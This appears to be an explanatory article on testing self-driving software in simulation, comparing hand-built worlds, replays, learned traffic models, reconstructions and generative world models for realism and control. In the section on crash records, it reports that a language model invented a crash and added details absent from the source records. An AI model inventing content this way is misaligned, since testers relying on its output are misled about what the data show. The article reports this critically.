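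Checking whether anything else changed requires separating consequences of the request from side effects. It is a consequence if the driver behind brakes because the car brakes for the pedestrian, but a side effect if the pedestrian's coat changes colour or a parked van disappears. The two runs should be identical until the car is 38 m away, so any earlier difference is either a side effect or chance.

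Realism covers appearance, motion and the combinations of conditions that occur together. For appearance, many researchers use the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares statistics of real and generated videos after a neural network has reduced each video to a list of features. A related measure, FID, does this for single images. Lower is better for both, but neither measures whether driving software reacts the same way to real and generated video. *WorldLens*, a benchmark of generated driving scenes by Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025), therefore also measures the distance between the paths a driving model plans from a real video and from its generated counterpart. The researchers found that even good-looking scenes can reduce the accuracy of object detection or segmentation by 30 to 50 per cent.

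For motion, testers can use the Wasserstein distance. In the simplest case, a program sorts the real and the simulated values, pairs them in order and averages the differences. If three real pedestrians walk at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 m/s and three simulated ones at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, the distance is (0.8 + 1.1 + 1.4) ÷ 3 = 1.1 m/s. This measure misses implausible combinations of values. If a program shuffled the recorded speeds among the recorded scenes, the distance would still be zero, although some cars would drive fast through dense fog. Testers can detect this by comparing how often pairs of values, such as high speed and dense fog, occur together in the simulation and in real traffic.

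The five main ways of making scenes handle the pedestrian request as follows:

| Kind of scene | How the tester makes the request | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built game-engine world | change 38 to 36 | artificial looks and motion |
| Replay of a recorded drive | delay her recorded path | other road users don't react |
| Learned traffic model | script her, or steer the model towards the goal | unnatural movement |
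| 3D reconstruction | delay her reconstructed figure | artefacts away from the recorded path |
| Generative world model | edit a layout or write a text prompt | side effects, different results each time |

### Hand-built worlds

In a hand-built world, artists model the streets, cars and people, and a game engine draws them. The program stores every position as a number, so testers can set the trigger distance directly.

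Even here, the result only approximates the request. With time steps of 0.05 seconds, a car at 15 m/s moves 0.75 m per step, and the pedestrian starts moving at the first step in which the car is close enough. A requested shift of 2 m in her start therefore becomes either 1.5 or 2.25 m. With steps of 0.15 seconds, as in the SimFusion study, the start shifts by 2.25 m or, in 11 per cent of cases, not at all.

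CARLA can also place fewer pedestrians and vehicles in a scene than the tester requested. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), it doesn't record how many it placed, so a tester who requests 50 pedestrians and gets 43 would have to count them to find out.

Studies differ on how repeatable such simulations are. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 per cent of tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined. Osikowicz and colleagues reported a third for CARLA. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured the variation between repeated CARLA runs and describes conditions under which it becomes negligible. Testers should measure this variation on their own computers before they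 interpret a 2 m change.

The realism of these worlds is limited by what their builders put in. For example, CARLA's weather settings are independent of each other, so testers can combine heavy rain with a cloudless sky.

### Keeping controlled scenes plausible with Scenic

If a program places 12 cars at random, many will face sideways or overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language that avoids this. A Scenic program gives each property of a scene a fixed value or a probability distribution, and sets conditions that the scene must meet. By default, cars are placed on a road facing in the direction of traffic, and objects can't overlap.

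Behaviours can depend on what happens during the run. The pedestrian's could look like this, where CrossRoad is a walking behaviour that the tester has defined:

```
behavior CrossWhenClose(trigger):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
        wait
    do CrossRoad()
```

Calling it with 36 instead of 38 carries out the request, as long as the tester also fixes everything the program would otherwise draw at random. Calling it with Range(30, 60) draws a new trigger distance for every run. The command "mutate" adds small random changes to an object's position and heading, which helps testers explore scenes similar to a known failure. Fremont and colleagues also ran the same program in two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL.

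In Scenic, a "require" statement sets a condition that must always hold, and "require[0.5]" sets one that must hold at least half the time. Scenic enforces a hard condition by rejecting scenes that violate it, which can change the distribution of scenes in ways the tester did not intend. Suppose fog density ranges from 0 to 1 and speed from 10 to 30 m/s, both uniformly. To make drivers slow down in fog, the tester requires the speed to be at most 30 − 20 × fog density. Half of all draws break this rule, and most of those have dense fog. The share of scenes with a fog density above 0.5 therefore falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent. The rule was meant to make foggy scenes more plausible, but it also made them rarer. The tester can avoid this by drawing the fog density first and then drawing a speed from the range allowed at that density.

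Plausibility rules can also exclude dangerous scenes. By default, Scenic requires every object to be visible from the ego vehicle when a run begins, so testers have to turn this rule off to include a pedestrian who starts out of sight.

*A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) points out that, unlike learned scene generators, Scenic needs no training data and lets anyone read in the program why a scene looks the way it does. Scenic also has the distributions and declared conditions that Paracosm lacks. But the simulator draws the scenes, so a plausible arrangement of cars can still look artificial. For scenes without movement, *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) offers a partial check by using a Scenic program to search labelled recordings for real scenes that match it. If perception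 also fails on those scenes, the simulated failure is more believable.

### Scenarios from crash records

Another way to make controlled scenes more realistic is to base them on real crashes. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles from NHTSA's records. They dropped reports with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. Of these, they kept the 235 in which both vehicles drove straight on or turned, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements.

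A program sorted the 235 crashes into 20 clusters by road type, roadworks, the two vehicles' movements and the wording of the report. For each cluster, the language model GPT-5.2 rewrote a description to suit the simulator and converted it into settings such as speeds and initial gaps. It then adjusted the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together. The system under test was a simple rule-based driver.

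Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched the road type, roadworks and movements of their cluster. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it. It made no difference in one and increased the gap from 3.6 to 8.0 in the other.

The other four scenarios had ended in a collision before any adjustment, and all four contained roadworks. In one of them, the language model had mistakenly added the roadworks, which were absent from the crashes in that cluster. Parashar and Fan observed that the rule-based driver reacts less to cones than to vehicles, so the failure looks genuine, but that scenario no longer reflects the crash records. Roadworks were also much rarer in the records (9 of 235 crashes) than in the scenarios (4 of 20).

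The language model also deliberately added details that weren't in the crash records. One cluster's reports contained no useful information about the incident, so the model invented a crash. In other clusters, it made the second driver brake suddenly because the simulator had a ready-made driver that does this. Since the system under test drives itself, testers also can't make it repeat what the real vehicle did. A scenario based on a crash record is therefore not a reconstruction of the crash. The method uses the records mainly as a source of ideas, including conditions that testers might not think of. It keeps the control of a simple simulator, where a tester can change the initial gap by exactly 2 m.

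### Replayed drives

A replay moves road users along paths from a real drive, so their motion and the combination of conditions are realistic. However, the recording contains the time the pedestrian started but no trigger distance. To make her start when the car is 2 m closer, the tester can delay her path by 0.13 seconds, the time a car at 15 m/s takes to cover that distance.

This works only if the new software approaches the way the recorded car did. If it drives the preceding four seconds at 12 m/s instead of 15 m/s, it is 50 m away when she starts instead of 38 m. The tester can make her start when the car reaches a set distance rather than at a set time, but everyone else still follows the recorded timing. With larger changes, a cyclist who passed behind her in the recording could ride straight through her.

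Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), a trade press report on the Chinese company Baidu, says that replay data become invalid as soon as a new software version changes lane a second earlier than the old one. That is true if another car is close, as the rear-end collisions in *AETHER* show, but the replay would still be usable on an empty stretch of road. Testers can set a limit, for example by discarding a run once the ego vehicle is more than a metre from its recorded position while another road user is nearby.

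### Learned traffic models

A learned traffic model predicts each road user's next movement from the map and the movements of the others, and repeats this at every time step, so the other road users can react. But the model also determines when a pedestrian starts moving, which the tester wanted to decide.

One solution is to script the pedestrian and let the model control everyone else. The pedestrian then starts at 36 m, and the drivers respond. If the model draws their responses at random, the tester has to fix the random seed or repeat both versions many times.

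The other solution is guidance. A diffusion model turns random noise into paths in many small steps. At each step, guidance pushes the paths towards a goal, such as reaching a certain point at a certain time. This push competes with what the model has learned about normal movement, so the paths may miss the goal if the push is weak, or include movements that nobody would make if it is strong. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong guidance towards collisions results in jittery paths, abnormal acceleration and cars leaving the road. Its method generates all movements in one step, then adjusts only the vehicles with the shortest time to collision and penalises leaving the road.

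Some methods give testers much coarser control. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), testers keep the starting scene and change only a label for the type of manoeuvre. Near misses became more common with more challenging labels, so the control works, but testers can't use a label to specify a distance such as 2 m.

*AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both realism and control. A language model first controls two cars on a highway to carry out an instruction such as "cut in and cause a rear-end collision". A diffusion model then redraws all the paths to look more natural, guided by a few points that the cars should still pass through. In the table, the distance from real driving is the average of the Wasserstein distances for speed and acceleration. The last column gives the share of scenarios that followed the instruction.

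| Method | Distance from real driving | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| LD-Scene, a guided diffusion model | 0.72 | 55% |
| AnchorDrive | 1.15 | 81% |
| AnchorDrive, first step only | 2.43 | 85% |
| LLMscenario, a language model alone | 7.64 | 78% |

Jiang and colleagues call the drop from 85 to 81 per cent a necessary trade-off for more realistic paths. The drop is small, and with 100 scenarios per version, chance alone would often produce one this large. LLMscenario is also worse than AnchorDrive in both columns, so the table doesn't show a fixed trade-off between realism and control.

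The results are weak evidence about driving software, because the program planned the ego vehicle's path as well. Real software controlling the ego vehicle may brake and avoid the planned collision. The realism measure compares scenarios with normal driving, which contains hardly any collisions, so a scenario with a perfect score would be useless as a dangerous test.

### Reconstructed places

A 3D reconstruction lets testers view a recorded street from new positions. Gaussian splatting, a common method, represents the street as a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs. A program adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and transparency until the images drawn from them match the recorded ones. Moving objects can have their own groups of blobs, so testers can move each object separately.

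To carry out the request, the tester starts the pedestrian's group of blobs 0.13 seconds later. At 2.8 m/s, this puts her only 37 cm behind her recorded position, so image quality should hardly drop. Larger changes may leave her shadow behind on the pavement, if its colour belongs to the ground's blobs, and a hole where she originally stood, if no camera ever saw what was behind her.

The ego vehicle's movement usually causes more trouble. Waymo (2026) reports that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never saw the missing parts. If the car stays in its lane and brakes for the pedestrian, its view stays close to the recording. If it swerves into the next lane, the parked cars may smear or tear. The software might then brake for a smear, and the tester would record a failure that can't happen on the road.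 Artefacts are most likely during evasive manoeuvres, which are among the most important runs when searching for collisions.

A reconstruction also makes only the appearance of a scene realistic. The traffic in it still has to come from a script, a replay or a learned model.

### Generative world models

A generative world model learns from large amounts of video to predict what the sensors will record next. It doesn't need a 3D model of the street, so it can fill in parts that no camera has filmed.

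In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which is adapted from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. According to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, that model stays consistent for minutes and lets users change the world with text while it runs. Waymo's version produces both camera and lidar data. Testers can change how the ego vehicle drives, edit the layout of the scene (including roads, traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users), or describe the time of day, the weather or a whole scene in words.

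A text prompt is poorly suited to the pedestrian request because prompts usually describe much larger changes than "she starts two metres later". The layout is more suitable. Waymo's announcement shows example scenes that follow a layout, but gives no figures for how closely they follow it or how much else changes.

Prompts are most useful for conditions that are hard to build by hand, but even there, changing a prompt can have unintended side effects. Suppose a tester changes "afternoon" to "dusk" to find out whether low light causes a crash. Other cars would realistically switch on their headlights. But if the model also makes the road wet or gives the pedestrian a darker coat, the tester can't attribute a crash to the light alone. Testers can run an object detector on the videos from both prompts and discard pairs in which anything unrelated has changed, although this misses whatever the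 detector doesn't recognise.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Two months later, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a real road. This shows that being able to generate a flood isn't enough, though it doesn't show that the World Model failed. Testers also have to vary the road speed and the water depth, and the simulation has to include the water's effect on the car.

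### What BirdDreams measured

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, November 2026), from Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST, reports more figures. Its world model generates two videos at once, one showing the view from the car's front camera and the other a schematic map of the scene from above. The map shows vehicles as simple boxes at a fixed scale, which makes their movement easier for the model to learn. The two halves of the network exchange information throughout, so movements on the map influence the camera view and vice versa.

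To test control, the researchers gave each model the path of a real car and generated a video. They reconstructed one path from the generated video and another from the real one, and measured the average distance between the two paths. The table gives this path error, presumably in metres, and the FVD for two collections of recorded drives.

| Model | Path error, PhysicalAI-AV | FVD, PhysicalAI-AV | Path error, nuScenes | FVD, nuScenes |
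|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdDreams | 3.83 | 239 | 3.42 | 294 |
| OmniDreams with path input | 5.88 | 272 | 5.38 | 343 |
| GEM | 6.59 | 336 | 5.55 | 386 |
| DrivingDojo | 9.87 | 410 | 3.81 | 407 |

BirdDreams has the best figures for both control and realism. Seo and colleagues emphasise that its path error is about 35 per cent lower than that of OmniDreams, the system it builds on. On nuScenes, though, DrivingDojo's path error is within about 10 per cent of BirdDreams's.

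An average error of 3.8 m is almost twice the 2 m in the pedestrian request. Some of the error may come from reconstructing the paths, and errors that are the same in two runs would cancel out when the runs are compared. Still, a tester can't assume that the generated car is 36 m from the pedestrian because the commands specify that distance.

BirdDreams has no setting for when a pedestrian starts moving. Users can edit the first frame of the map by adding vehicles or changing their positions and headings, and the model then predicts what everyone does. The map is about 69 m across with the ego vehicle in the middle, so it reaches only about 35 m ahead. A pedestrian 36 or 38 m ahead wouldn't be on it yet.

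Users can also supply the whole map video and have the model generate the matching camera view. This gives them much more control over movement, but the other vehicles follow the map video and no longer react. Because the map moves with the ego vehicle, users would also have to know that vehicle's path in advance or redraw the map as it drives.

Chance is another obstacle. Seo and colleagues show pairs of runs with the same first image, road and ego path but different random seeds, in which one run ends in a collision and the other doesn't. They present this as a strength, since real drivers' reactions also vary, but it means testers need more runs. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian with 30 per cent of seeds at 38 m and with 50 per cent at 36 m. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent probability takes about 93 runs at each distance. Using the same seed for both distances would make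 each run repeatable, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of distance, because changing one input can affect every part of the generated video.

The researchers also asked 25 people to compare videos in which the ego vehicle departed from its recorded path. Participants found the surrounding traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57 per cent of 375 comparisons, and in OmniDreams in 24 per cent. Both models received a map of the road for this test. Participants listed faults only in the video they liked less. These faults included a missing reaction to another vehicle in about 46 per cent of the rejected BirdDreams videos and 33 per cent of the rejected OmniDreams videos. Reactions thus seem to be a relatively weak point of BirdDreams, even though participants preferred it overall.

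None of these tests put driving software in control. Liang and colleagues did so with earlier world models, and in almost all of them the car collided with something or drifted off the road, including in models whose videos looked realistic. The driving software may have caused some of these failures, but that is hard to tell without a matching run on a real road.

### Credible failures or explainable ones

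Realism matters because engineers have to believe a failure before they spend weeks on it. If a camera system misses a pedestrian in a game engine, the cause may be her plastic-looking skin, but that explanation is much weaker if the system otherwise handles the simulated images like real ones. Realistic scenes can also contain difficult details that nobody thought to specify. Baidu has a practical reason to want realism too, since every new version of its software needs more than 700,000 km of supervised road testing, according to Gasgoo.

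Engineers need control over a scene to find the cause of a crash, even when the crash is realistic. They have to change one thing at a time, as in the earlier search for a failure's boundary. They also need control to compare software versions. If the traffic reacts differently to each version, the new one may have fewer crashes because it met easier traffic.

Which argument is stronger depends on the system being tested. A motion planner that takes a list of objects as input needs realistic motion but not realistic images, so testers can leave appearance out of the simulation and lose no control over it. For a camera system, realistic appearance matters most, and for an end-to-end system, appearance and motion both matter.

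Game engines and world models can also be used together. A tester can find a collision in a hand-built game engine world, export the movements, and have a world model draw the same scene in 20 different ways. If the camera system misses the pedestrian in 18 of them, her appearance in the game engine probably didn't cause the failure. If it detects her in all 20, the game engine's rendering is the first thing to investigate. This method requires a world model that follows the exported movements closely, which is a good reason to publish measurements of how closely world models do so.

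### Whether newer systems remove the tradeoff

BirdDreams improved on OmniDreams in both realism and control, which suggests that more realism doesn't always mean less control. The map that helps the model predict traffic also helps it follow a path. Following a path didn't clearly reduce the quality of its videos either: FVD improved from 271 to 239 on one dataset and from 309 to 294 on the other, while FID worsened from 10.7 to 11.8 and from 11.5 to 14.8. But these were the paths of the real cars, which makes the videos more like the real ones, so a path that no human driver took would be a harder test.

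Better models can't remove all of the conflict between realism and control, because a tester can't dictate what other drivers do and also leave them free to react. For example, if a tester fixes the pedestrian's start at 36 m and also requires the car behind to stay exactly 10 m away, that car's driver has no choice. At best, a simulator can let testers choose, for each road user, between a script and free reactions. Better models could, in principle, avoid side effects such as a changed coat.

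For now, the newer systems have mostly replaced one problem with another. Older simulators had obvious weaknesses, such as artificial pedestrians and replayed cars that didn't react to other road users. World models look better and their traffic reacts, but testers can no longer read the differences between two runs from a list of settings and have to measure them in the video.

Researchers see the conflict between control and realism as unresolved. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) finds that existing methods struggle to combine precise control with realistic interaction and closed-loop use. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, adds computational efficiency as a third competing demand and identifies no method that satisfies all three. It warns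 that simulated road users controlled by a tester's requests can drift into behaviour that is consistent within the simulator but that no human driver has shown. It therefore recommends that models output an uncertainty estimate when a request falls outside their training data. For example, a tester who requests a pedestrian moving at 10 m/s would get a warning along with the video.
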